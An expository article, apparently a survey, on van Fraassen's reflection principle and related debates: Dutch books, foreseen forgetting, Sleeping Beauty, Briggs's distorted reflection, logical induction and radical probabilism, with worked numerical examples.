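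Mahtani reaches a similar conclusion in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* by borrowing a test from logic. On her account, a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The bets used to argue for the ordinary rules of probability pass this test, but those used to argue for reflection fail it, because they lose only if "her credence tomorrow is 0.8" keeps its usual meaning. Rescorla rejects the test, arguing that people bet on what a sentence actually means, so what else it could have meant doesn't affect whether they will lose.

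### Distance from one's future credences

Some philosophers want to know what is wrong with an opinion that violates reflection, apart from any losses it might lead to. The philosopher Robbie Williams offered an answer based on the distance between present and future credences, which Pettigrew describes in a blog post, *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization*. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in some claim. She is about to read an instrument that will show 1, 2 or 3, and she plans to adopt a credence of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the reading. A present credence of 0.3 would be closer to all three, so she is further from her next credence than she needs to be, whatever the instrument shows. Williams takes this as a sign of irrationality.

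Pettigrew's own version compares expected accuracy. A present credence of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, whichever of the three later credences is used to calculate it. A present credence of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.13, 0.17 or 0.21, depending on the later credence used. Lower Brier scores mean greater accuracy, so 0.3 has higher expected accuracy than 0.5 in all three cases.

Applied to a single claim, these arguments show only that a present credence should lie within the range of possible later ones. They don't rule out 0.25, even if she is nearly sure that the instrument will show 1. To show that her credence should equal the average of the later ones, weighted by their probabilities, Williams and Pettigrew apply the argument to all her opinions at once, including those about the instrument. Her present opinions must then be a weighted average of the three later sets,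 with the same weights for every claim. After seeing a 1 she will be certain that it showed 1, and after seeing a 2 or a 3 she will be certain it did not. The weight on the first set must therefore equal her present probability of a 1, and the other two weights are fixed in the same way. With those weights, her present credence in any claim equals her expected future credence.

Pettigrew doubts that closeness to one's future credences is worth wanting for its own sake. A person might want it because she expects those credences to be accurate. But if she is judging by her present credences, she already has a reason to conditionalize, because the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had already shown that this updating rule has the best expected accuracy. The appeal to closeness therefore seems unnecessary. Williams answered in a comment on the post that he regards the later credences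 as the ideal ones to have on the evidence, and needless distance from them as a sign that something is wrong. Pettigrew replied that if they are ideal only relative to the person's starting opinions, it is unclear why being near them has value.

In Huttegger's accuracy argument, a person judges her later credence by her present one. The argument covers what the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls black-box learning, in which a person knows that her credence may change but can't say what she will learn. Nora, for example, now thinks that if her credence reaches 0.8 tomorrow, the chance of rain is 0.7. In that case, her expected Brier score is 0.22 if she keeps 0.8 and 0.21 if she settles on 0.7 (lower is better). If her credence falls to 0.4, she thinks the chance is 0.5, and her expected score is 0.26 if she keeps 0.4 and 0.25 if she settles on 0.5. She therefore now expects to be more accurate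 if she corrects tomorrow's first impression. Once she plans to do so, her possible later credences are 0.7 and 0.5, and she satisfies reflection.

Huttegger shows that the result holds for a wide class of accuracy measures, as long as a person's own credence always has the best expected score by her own estimate. The argument assumes that Nora can describe in advance every credence she might reach and can plan around it. It also counts only against her plan for tomorrow, so if she can't control what she will think, it gives her no reason to change her credence of 0.6 today. Huttegger accepts limits of this kind, and claims only that reflection is required of someone who cares about nothing but consistency or truth.

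### Reflection and conditionalization

Van Fraassen also argued that people who accept conditionalization have already accepted reflection, since conditionalizing makes a person's present credence an average of her possible later ones. He found it remarkable that critics had not raised the same complaints against conditionalization long before.

Weisberg (2007) argues in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge* that neither conditionalization nor reflection entails the other. The bridge forecaster from earlier could follow either one while violating the other. Conditionalizing would take her from 0.30 to 0.6 if the bridge passes its inspection and to 0.1 if it fails. Suppose a psychologist has wrongly persuaded her that good news makes her reckless and that she will jump to 0.8 after a pass, when in fact she will conditionalize perfectly. Today she expects a credence of 0.8 with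 probability 0.4 and 0.1 with probability 0.6, which averages 0.38 rather than her current 0.30, so she violates reflection even though she follows conditionalization. If she instead fully expects to conditionalize, she satisfies reflection today, even if she panics after the inspection and violates conditionalization by dropping to 0.2.

Conditionalization therefore implies reflection only if the forecaster is certain that she will conditionalize and knows her own credences. Weisberg thinks such assumptions about self-knowledge are poor, and concludes that the principles are "two quite independent epistemic norms". This undermines van Fraassen's attempt to use the popularity of conditionalization to support reflection.

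The link is much tighter for plans. Suppose that the forecaster has a plan that assigns a full set of credences to each inspection result, and that each set is certain of its own result. Van Fraassen proved in 1999 that her present credences equal the average of the planned ones, for every claim, if and only if the plan is to conditionalize. Pettigrew's post gives a short proof. Apply the averaging rule to the claim "the bridge passes and opens". The credences planned for a fail give this claim zero, so only the pass contributes, and

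P(passes and opens) = P(passes) × (planned credence in opening after a pass).

Dividing both sides by P(passes) shows that her planned credence equals her present conditional credence of 0.6. The averaging rule has to hold for every claim, because if she checked it only for the claim that the bridge will open, a plan to move to 0.45 after a pass and 0.20 after a fail would also average 0.30.

Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) extends the connection to people who can't say what they will learn. An observer can represent their change of opinion as conditioning if and only if a general form of reflection connects their present credences with their later ones. The observer can therefore treat black-box learning that satisfies reflection as learning from evidence that the person never put into words. Weisberg's point still stands, because a theorem about plans or representations can't guarantee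 that anyone will carry out the plan.

### Opinion as a commitment

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest his case on betting, because he thought betting arguments relied on an oversimplified model of how people make decisions. He used the example of a weather forecaster, Piero, who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates it for the morning news. Piero follows a manual he wrote, which implies that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. Van Fraassen thinks the manual is plainly defective, and that nobody needs to place a bet to see this. Listeners deciding tonight whether to take an umbrella tomorrow want the best available estimate of the morning forecast, and Piero's own procedures show that 50% is too high.

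Van Fraassen drew a weaker principle from this case, General Reflection, which requires a person's current opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may hold at a given later time. It applies even to people with no exact credences, such as someone who thinks only that rain is two to three times as likely as not. It also allows for modesty, because a person who suspects that she will be overconfident or too cautious has a wider range of possible later opinions.

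For a single claim this is a lenient test. The earlier forecaster who was at 0.30 and foresaw either 0.25 or 0.90 passes it, although her expected credence was 0.38. But van Fraassen means the principle to cover every estimate a person makes, and for people with exact credences the 1984 formula then follows again. Suppose Nora can buy a $1 ticket on rain for 80 cents, in a deal that takes effect only if her credence tomorrow is 0.8. Tomorrow she will value the deal at zero either way, because the price is fair if her credence is 0.8 and there is no deal if it is 0.4. Since zero is her only possible valuation tomorrow, she should also value the deal at zero today. But she values it at minus 5 cents, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will make her pay 80 cents for a ticket worth 70. Nora therefore fails the test for the deal, even though she passes it for rain. The derivation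 assumes that she will know her own credence tomorrow, an assumption Rescorla and Weisberg reject.

Van Fraassen gives a voluntarist account of why Piero, or anyone else, must answer for opinions he doesn't yet hold. He treats holding an opinion as something a person does and takes responsibility for, more like making a promise than having a temperature. He imagines proposing marriage to a woman who replies that she fully intends to marry him and that, statistically, 78% of such intentions lead to a wedding. Her facts may be right, but she has described her intention as an outsider would and has not committed herself. He thinks a person who says "I give this 60%, and I'm going to give it 80% tomorrow" makes a similar mistake about her own judgment.

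Van Fraassen connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It will rain tomorrow, and I don't believe that it will" could easily be true, but nobody can coherently assert it. Van Fraassen holds that violations of reflection are incoherent in the same broad sense. They are faults in what a person commits herself to and need not involve a contradiction between facts.

The commitment matters most when the evidence is against it. In one of van Fraassen's examples, scientists discover that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, the view that everything is physical. One of the scientists, who is not a materialist, learns that she will have the deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she should say that, having been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than forecast her conversion as she might forecast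 going grey. He compares her to people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains and who, if the chilblains get worse, require more pain before predicting it. If the deficiency is too strong for her to correct for, he says that what she has in five years will not be a genuine opinion of hers, and reflection does not apply to it.

This defense makes the principle hard to refute, perhaps too hard, because a defender can classify any apparent counterexample as either a lapse the person should resolve to avoid or a state that does not count as opinion. Most foreseen errors seem to fall between these two. For example, a person may know from long experience that she gets too optimistic about her own projects and that resolving not to has never helped. Van Fraassen concedes that people can foresee their own lapses, and he does not think badly of everyone who lets one happen. He compares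 them to someone who thinks cheating on taxes is wrong but is going to do it anyway.

Spohn (2023) notes that few philosophers now accept reflection without restrictions. Beardman (2013) agrees that it fails for imperfect reasoners as a rule about which opinions deserve trust, but argues that it is really about what a person is doing when she declares a belief, and that it limits how she can endorse her future self as a thinker. According to Huttegger, practical costs aside, a person can't violate reflection and also think that she will form her later credences rationally. So someone who is 60% confident today and sure she will be 80% confident tomorrow must either move to 80% now or admit that she doesn't trust the process that will change her mind.

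## Which foreseen changes of mind should be ignored?

People sometimes have good reason to distrust an opinion they know they will hold. In 1991 Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes anyone who takes it 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman about to take LSQ knows what her credence will be in an hour, so the reflection principle requires her to be 99% confident now. But taking the drug is no evidence about whether she can fly, so she should ignore the coming change. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't require her to be confident now, because it applies only to people who are sure they will conditionalize, and she is sure she won't.

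Ulysses breaks the same assumption. He believes that steering toward the rocks would be a disaster, but he expects that once he hears the Sirens he will believe it leads to peace and happiness. He has himself tied to the mast, which makes sense only if he regards the later belief as a danger. Van Fraassen argues that a state like this is not a genuine opinion, but this defense works best for extreme cases. He admits that there is a continuum, from words that a hypnotist has planted to the confidence of a diner who feels able to drive home after wine and brandy. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed restricting the principle to changes that the person herself considers reasonable, though it is difficult to say which changes those are.

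### Forgetting and losing track of time

William Talbott's counterexample relies on ordinary forgetting. A man is certain that he is eating spaghetti for dinner. In a year he will have forgotten this dinner but will remember that he had spaghetti one evening in ten, so he can foresee that his credence that he ate spaghetti tonight will be 10%. He obviously shouldn't doubt it now. The assumption that fails is that he will keep the information he has. Van Fraassen answers such cases by saying that in a year the man should decline to give a probability for any single evening and say only how often he used to eat spaghetti. This would save the principle, but 10% seems a sensible estimate for someone who remembers only the average.

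Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that the man's later opinion should still constrain his present one. He compares two ways of deferring to a weather forecaster. Someone who treats her as an expert adopts whatever probability she gives. But suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and she gives rain a 5% chance because she doesn't know. He should then adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, which Elga calls treating her as a guru. Applied to a later self, the rule is

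P(A given that my later credences are P_later) = P_later(A given X),

where X is everything the person knows now that the later self will not. The man's later self would be nearly certain of the spaghetti if he could add what the man now sees and tastes, so the rule tells the man to stay certain.

Frank Arntzenius's Shangri-La example shows that a person can lose information without any fault in her memory. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, they will replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains when she arrives. She goes by the mountains, so nobody will tamper with her memory, and on the path she is certain where she is. But once she arrives, she will realize that she would have the same memories whichever way she had come, and her credence that she came by the mountains will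 fall to one half.

This fall seems reasonable, but it doesn't come from conditionalization, which can never lower a credence of 1. While she is on the path, the traveller should ignore the coming fall. Elga's rule gives this result too, because her later self would be certain of the mountains if she could add what the traveller now sees to her evidence.

Elga's rule needs a further amendment for people who lose track of time. A passenger without a watch thinks there is a 50% chance that her train will ever come, and is sure that if it comes, it will come in exactly one hour. She can foresee that after 55 minutes her credence will be about 40%, because she will suspect that the hour is already up. (It will be exactly 40% if, going by her sense of time alone, she would give a one-in-three chance that the hour has passed.) But she has no reason to lower her credence at the start. Elga's solution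 is for her to defer to what she will think in 55 minutes on the supposition that exactly 55 minutes have passed, which is still 50%.

Sleeping Beauty is the best-known puzzle of this kind. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. Only if the coin landed tails do they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. "Thirders" think her credence in heads should be one third when she wakes, because she could be in any of three equally likely situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. "Halfers" think it should still be one half, because she always knew she would wake.

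If the thirders are right, Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will drop from one half to one third, and she should ignore the drop. Elga accepts the philosopher Terence Horgan's explanation that she loses information about what time it is. A thirder passes Elga's amended test because, if she supposes that it is Monday, two equally likely situations remain and her credence in heads is again one half.

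The dispute between halfers and thirders remains open. Schwarz, on his philosophy blog (*Posts on: Bayesianism*), holds that conditionalization is inadequate for beliefs about what time it is, and that the answer depends on whether rationality requires a person's beliefs to fit together over time. If it does, he finds one half most plausible. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, instead links the answer to decision theory, arguing that people who judge acts by their effects should favor one third, while those who judge them by what they indicate should favor one half.

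### When reflection follows from the rules of probability

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) argues that a person should follow van Fraassen's principle if she is certain that she will conditionalize and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that the person knows her own credences, accepts conditionalization as the right rule, and will receive exactly one of her possible bodies of evidence.

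Given all this, reflection follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose her later credence in A is r. She must have learned something that, by her current credences, makes the probability of A equal to r. Several pieces of evidence might do that, but A has probability r given each of them, so it also has probability r given that she learned one of them.

Few people are certain that they will always conditionalize on true evidence. Briggs therefore gives a second formula, which applies to everyone else:

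P(A given P_later(A) = r) = r − D_r.

D_r is how far she expects r to exceed the credence her evidence would support, averaged over the ways she might arrive at r. It is negative if she expects to be too cautious.

Suppose an art dealer has a credence of 0.5 that a painting is genuine. Tonight a laboratory will run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, so a positive result should raise her credence to 0.8 and a negative one should lower it to 0.2. But there is a 20% chance that a rival will drug her coffee, which would make her credence 0.8 regardless of the result. She won't be able to tell whether she was drugged.

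| What happens | Probability | Credence tomorrow | Credence the report supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive report, drugged or not | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Negative report, drugged | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Negative report, not drugged | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Her expected credence tomorrow is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, six points above today's. She could reach 0.8 after either a positive or a negative report. The excess is zero if the report is positive and 0.6 if it is negative. Weighted by probability, the average excess is (0.50 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.6) / 0.60 = 0.1. Her credence now, conditional on being at 0.8 tomorrow, should therefore be 0.7. A credence of 0.2 needs no correction, since only an undrugged dealer can reach it. The corrected figures average 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is her credence today, so she has no reason to change it.

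The drug would be easier to deal with if it instead pushed her to 0.99. No laboratory report could take her that high, so on the supposition that she reaches 0.99, she would know that the drug was the cause and stay at 0.5. She could also trust a later credence of 0.8 completely. Careful arithmetic is needed only when a distortion leads to a believable opinion. Elga makes a similar point about forecasters. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad.

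A smaller correction applies to Patrick Maher's example of Persi, an eloquent magician. A listener is 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but she also knows that he can make anyone certain that he does. If Persi doesn't know, he guesses, and half his guesses are right. So her credence in heads, given that she will become certain of it, should be 0.95. This holds even if Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but she won't notice.

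D_r can also be zero for someone who expects to reason badly. The philosophers Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe "Rational Joe", who knows that he may misjudge his evidence but thinks he is as likely to overrate it as to underrate it. His expected errors cancel, so he should follow reflection. Briggs considers this a lucky coincidence, since they cancel only because Joe doesn't know which way he will err. Even so, a general awareness of being fallible is no reason to dismiss a foreseen change of mind unless the person also has some idea of the direction of the error.

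One of the supposed counterexamples is not an exception. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small university who thinks she has strong evidence for a discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position develop justified doubts about their discoveries within three months. Briggs replies that she should lower her credence now if she expects the contrary evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly. Giving up a hypothesis before that evidence arrives may seem wrong, but Briggs's reply seems right, because the record of her colleagues' failed discoveries is evidence the scientist already has. She may still have practical reasons to carry on as if she were confident.

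### Incoherence and self-doubt

Even if the dealer is right to think that she may be drugged, a bookmaker can still build a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. Briggs explains this by arguing that such bets can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. A man who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because his beliefs can't both be true. If he instead believes that he *holds* these two beliefs, he only doubts himself. He must be wrong about something, but his belief about himself could be true, and he may have good evidence for it.

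Briggs distinguishes the two by holding a set of bets fixed and working out how they would turn out in every possible situation, including situations where the person's credences are different. If the bets lose her money in every situation, they reveal incoherence. The bets against someone who fails to conditionalize do this, provided she can't be mistaken about what she has learned. The bets against someone who violates reflection are partly about her own credences and would make her money in some situations, so they show only that she suspects she will fail to conditionalize.

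Briggs sees nothing wrong with that suspicion when it is justified. The dealer may have been careless to accept coffee from a rival, but once she has drunk it she ought to doubt herself. This agrees with Huttegger's view of such bets and places the fault in tomorrow's credence rather than today's.

### Deferring to whichever self is better placed

Reflection normally concerns future credences, so it doesn't help someone who has already forgotten something. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) adds a rule about past credences. After a change for the worse, a person's credence in A, supposing that her earlier credence in A was r, should be r. Someone who can't remember when his dental appointment is can't coherently say, "I guess it's on Wednesday, but I think that yesterday I was still quite sure it was on Tuesday."

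The spaghetti example shows how this works when someone is unsure what his earlier opinion was. A year later, the man thinks there is a 10% chance that his earlier self was certain of spaghetti and a 90% chance that he was certain of something else. His present credence in spaghetti is the weighted average of those possible earlier credences, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Spohn thinks the same principle underlies people's efforts to fight forgetting, such as writing things down and building archives.

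Spohn combines the two rules into one, which is to defer to whichever state is superior. The person herself decides which state is superior, because Spohn wants to keep the rule separate from arguments about whether gut feelings or epiphanies improve opinions. He also claims that every change is either for the better or for the worse. Suppose a woman is firmly convinced today that she will be healthy next year, but tomorrow, without having learned anything, would be equally convinced of the opposite. She can't regard the switch as neutral, because it would look arbitrary to her and therefore like a change for the worse.

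Many real changes of mind mix learning with forgetting. In Spohn's example, someone learns of a meeting with the president and at the same moment forgets an earlier promise to meet the vice-president. Spohn proposes splitting such a change into two steps, but he has no general solution for cases where the forgetting comes first. The person can't fully trust her final beliefs, and she can't simply return to her original ones, because she has learned something since. She needs to know what she *would* have thought if she had learned the new facts without forgetting the old ones.

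He sees the same structure when a person weighs her evidence carefully and then hears that she may be short of oxygen. Spohn thinks Briggs's formula may be correct for these cases, but complains that it takes both steps at once. That is an advantage for the dealer, who can put numbers on the laboratory's reliability and on the risk of the drug, then use the formula to calculate exactly how far to trust tomorrow's opinion. People who can't estimate those numbers can only ask Spohn's question about what they would have thought.

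### When the evidence itself is unclear

A harder dispute concerns people who can't be sure what their evidence is, even though they neither forget nor malfunction. Gallow's *Updating for Externalists* defines internalists as those who think a person's evidence always settles what her total evidence is, and externalists as those who deny this.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe an agent awaiting a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she will learn this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will notice nothing and her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her credence in heads is now 0.5, but her expected future credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An externalist can say that she conditionalizes in both cases, on "heads" in the first and on nothing in the second. The second body of evidence leaves heads open, so it overlaps with the first,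 and the two don't form the partition that the proof of conservation needs.

When the coin lands tails, the agent can't work that out by noticing that she isn't certain of heads, because she doesn't know her own credences. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she is already certain of heads. Someone listening for a very faint knock may be in a similar state, if she would recognize a knock but can't tell silence from a knock she only half heard.

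If this is possible, people could deceive themselves on purpose. Gallow reports the philosopher Bernhard Salow's result that externalists who conditionalize could design experiments guaranteed to raise their credence in a claim.

Zollman and Dorst find that the agent's position is hard to sustain if she reliably acts on her credences and knows that she does. Suppose she has to post a price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she sees herself post 50 cents, she can infer that she isn't certain of heads, and therefore that the coin landed tails. Her credence in heads then drops to zero, and the average of her possible later credences is 0.5 again. If she doesn't draw the inference, a bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit by responding to her prices, but not if he must commit to all his offers in advance.

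The violation can last if her actions are an unreliable guide to her credences. Zollman and Dorst suggest that human minds may work this way, because some cognitive scientists think people make judgments by drawing a few random samples from their beliefs. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether such a person is rational. But they consider an agent irrational if she knows her own credences and will start to take seriously a possibility that she now rules out. A bookmaker can exploit this agent in every version of the argument.

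Philosophers disagree about what externalists should give up. Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, argues that they must deny either that conditionalizing is the rational way to update or that the rational way to update has the best expected accuracy. Zendejas Medina, in *Just as Planned*, thinks that conditionalization and uncertainty about one's evidence can be reconciled, because the main arguments for conditionalization are about plans. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, find that the usual accuracy argument for planning to conditionalize still applies to some people who are unreliable at carrying out their plans for what to believe.

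Anyone who can keep a record can partly avoid this problem. If the listener sets up a microphone and checks the recording at noon, she can observe silence and lower her credence accordingly. People who expect to notice good news but not its absence should keep a similar record before they trust a foreseen rise in their confidence.

### Asking where the change will come from

A person who foresees a change of mind should ask what will cause it. If she expects to learn something and respond to it sensibly, she should move now to the average of the credences she foresees. If she expects to forget something, she should keep her present credence and leave herself a note. If the cause is a drug, exhaustion or some other malfunction, she should ignore the change and, if possible, make sure nothing important depends on what she thinks at the time.

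Pressure from a crowd, or from a user who keeps objecting to a language model's answers, is harder to classify because it often comes with arguments. Suppose a juror has a credence of 0.4 that the defendant is guilty, and is sure that the other jurors will have brought her to 0.7 by the evening. Part of that change will be due to points she has missed, and part to the other jurors' impatience. She can ask what credence she would expect to have if she read the same points alone at home. If that is 0.5, the expected distortion is 0.2, and she should move to 0.5 now.

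Sometimes a person can't tell which kind of cause she is dealing with. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors believe that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that studying there would probably make her believe in God. She might see this as an education that would make her sensitive to evidence she now misses, or as a corruption of her standards. Suppose her credence that God exists is now 0.5, and she thinks the two explanations would be equally likely if she left with a credence of 0.9. The first would justify 0.9 and the second would leave her at 0.5, so her current credence, on the supposition that she will leave with 0.9, should be the average, 0.7.

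## What if the change will come from thinking and not from new evidence?

A person can change her mind just by thinking. Suppose a woman knows that the square root of 101 begins 10.04987 but has not worked out the next digit. Her credence that it is a 5 is 0.1. She squares 10.049875 and gets slightly less than 101, so the digit must be 5 or higher, and her credence rises to 0.2. She then squares 10.049876 and gets slightly more than 101, so she is certain that the digit is 5, although she has learned nothing new about the world.

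Conservation of expected evidence does not cover these changes, because it is a theorem about reasoners who obey the laws of probability, and those laws do not allow the woman with the pencil to be unsure of the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A true statement of arithmetic follows from any claim, even from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The perfect Bayesian's expected change from doing the sums is zero, but only because no sum could change her credence.

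Still, her credence before the first sum matched the average credence she expected to have after it. She thought she was equally likely to move to 0.2 or to zero, which averages 0.1. If she had expected to move to 0.4 on average, she would seem to have made a mistake, and several people have tried to explain what that mistake would be.

### Dynamic and personal probability

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone. In chess, for example, both players can see the whole position, yet a player's estimate of her chances goes up and down as she works through the possible moves. Good had recognized the problem by 1950, when he proposed weakening the laws of probability so that a limited reasoner could satisfy them.

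Standard probability theory requires a person to be certain of whatever is true in every logical possibility. Ian Hacking's paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) replaces logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Until the woman does her sums, all ten digits are possible in this sense, so she can spread her credence over them. A bookmaker who also hasn't worked out the digit can't be sure of winning money from her.

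Once she has listed the ten possible digits, the result of a sum works like the result of an experiment, and the usual proof of conservation applies. But a digit is an unusually simple case. A mathematician working on a hard problem can't list the arguments she might find, and some of the possibilities she takes seriously may contradict each other in ways she hasn't noticed. Hacking's approach allows her to stay uncertain until she sees a proof but, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it doesn't determine how confident she should be before then.

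### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues call their own answer logical induction. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a credence of 0.1 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 10 cents. Every day the reasoner posts new prices, while a slow process of deduction adds proven claims to a list.

The traders in this market are computer programs that use the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell. Their running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days, for example as its square or cube. Some such limit is necessary because a fast enough computer could work out the digit and take money from anyone who had priced it at 10 cents, which would show only that the computer had done more work.

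Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and then gains 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues define exploiting a market as being able to gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner meets their logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. The criterion weakens the rule against Dutch books by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power.

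They also prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion. The algorithm simulates the traders, gives them budgets, and combines them into one large trading firm. Each day it searches for prices that limit how much the firm can gain, whichever claims turn out to be true. The limit is half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, so the firm's total gain never exceeds a dollar. Such prices exist as long as small changes in price cause only small changes in what the traders buy.

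The resulting prices can be accurate long before anyone has a proof. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, the price of "the next output will be 0, 1 or 2" eventually approaches $1 on each new case, before anyone could have run the program. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting from the pattern. If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

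### Trusting one's later calculations

Two of the results in *Logical Induction* concern what the reasoner expects of its own later credences. The first, "no expected net update", is the counterpart of conservation of expected evidence. If Aₙ is the claim under consideration on day n, then

P_n(Aₙ) ≈ the expected value, on day n, of P_later(Aₙ),

where ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The reasoner's later credence may reflect new proofs or just more time to compute. In neither case can it go on expecting its credences to rise.

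The second result, "self-trust", is closer to van Fraassen's reflection principle. Very roughly, if the reasoner supposes that it will later give A a probability above 95%, it gives A at least 95% now on that supposition, even if it currently thinks A is unlikely.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose this rough form over van Fraassen's exact one because the exact one fails for some claims about the reasoner herself. Let A be the claim "tomorrow my credence in A will be below 0.5". If tomorrow's credence is exactly 0.5, A is false. So a reasoner should give A a probability of zero on the supposition that her credence tomorrow will be 0.5, but van Fraassen's rule requires 0.5. The later self in this example may be reasoning perfectly, unlike those in Christensen's drug and Talbott's spaghetti dinner examples, who are impaired or have forgotten something.

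Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets their criterion a logical inductor. It handles the paradox by never being quite sure what its later credence in A will be. If it supposes that this credence will be exactly 0.5, it gives A a very low probability, but if it supposes only that the credence will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives A about 0.5. The researchers compare this to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner and asks her how likely this claim is to be true: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Giving it 80% or more at that time would make it false, and giving it less would make it true, so her credence ends up so close to 80% that she can't tell which side the scanner will find it on.

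These results hold only in the long run. The gap between today's credence and the expected later one must eventually vanish, but the results put no useful limit on its size on a particular day. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still meet the criterion. The results also concern endless series of claims that a program can generate quickly, so a person who has a week to think about one question can't use them to learn whether her credence is off by one point or by forty. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that it does not choose what to think about.

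### When the balance itself is the standard

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey reached a similar position without worrying about mathematics. Conditionalization requires a person to learn some proposition for certain, and Jeffrey thought that people often don't. Someone who glances at a cloth in poor light may become 80% confident that it is red, but it isn't clear what proposition she has learned. In an imagined dialogue in Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism*, a defender of conditionalization suggests that she learned that she was looking at a cloth, or that a particular pattern of light reached her eyes. Jeffrey replies that she isn't certain of the first and doesn't know the second in detail.

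Jeffrey first offered a more general rule for such cases. If her credence that the cloth is red moves to 0.8, her new credence in any other claim B should be

0.8 × P(B given red) + 0.2 × P(B given not red).

This keeps her other opinions consistent with the new one, but she can still foresee the change. She could have a credence of 0.5 that the cloth is red and be sure that a glance will raise it to 0.8, without breaking the rule.

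He later gave up the idea that rational changes of mind must all follow a single rule, and called his new position radical probabilism. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* he still counts himself a Bayesian, though he admits that several other philosophers' definitions exclude him. In a talk, Demski described radical probabilism as more or less the same insight as logical induction.

*Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms 2006) shows that there are still constraints on how a person may change her credences, even when she has no evidence to point to. Skyrms makes no assumption about how beliefs change, and requires only that nobody be able to make a sure profit by trading bets at her prices today and tomorrow.

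His argument works much like the bets that cost Nora 5 cents whatever the weather. The bookmaker had to know her credence in rain on each day, but not why it had changed.

Van Fraassen's rule, and the averaging that follows from it, therefore apply to an hour's thought as much as to a weather report. Over many days, a person's credences must form a martingale. A conditionalizer's credences do so because she follows another rule, but for a radical probabilist, as Demski says, the martingale property is a basic condition on rational change.

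The argument has the weaknesses of every betting argument for reflection, including Christensen's objection about the married couple. Skyrms also assumes that someone will eventually find out whether each claim is true. That is reasonable for a digit, but some mathematical claims have no proof or disproof.

The betting argument applies to a pill that scrambles a person's beliefs as much as to careful thought. Demski answers that a radical probabilist trusts only the output of what he calls a "virtuous epistemic process", which a pill would interrupt. This seems right, but it doesn't follow from the bets. Demski admits that people often can't say exactly which continuations of their thinking count as virtuous. So the previous section's question about where a change will come from also arises when the change involves no evidence.

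Demski also argues that it is not enough for expected changes in belief to balance out. Suppose someone is sure that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Her credence in the second hypothesis will keep returning to 50%, and the next toss will then move it to 67% or 33%. It never settles, even though she always expects no change on average. He thinks a rational person would notice that her swings keep reversing and would start to react less. A conditionalizer might reply that she had ruled out a fair coin, so according to her own beliefs this could not happen. But people often rule out true hypotheses, in many cases because they never thought of them.

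Two people can each meet all these conditions without trusting each other. Demski expects them to agree eventually on matters where they get good feedback. Vovk (2023) proves a result of this kind in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*. If two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the whole future, either their forecasts converge or events discredit at least one forecaster.

### Agreement that costs nothing

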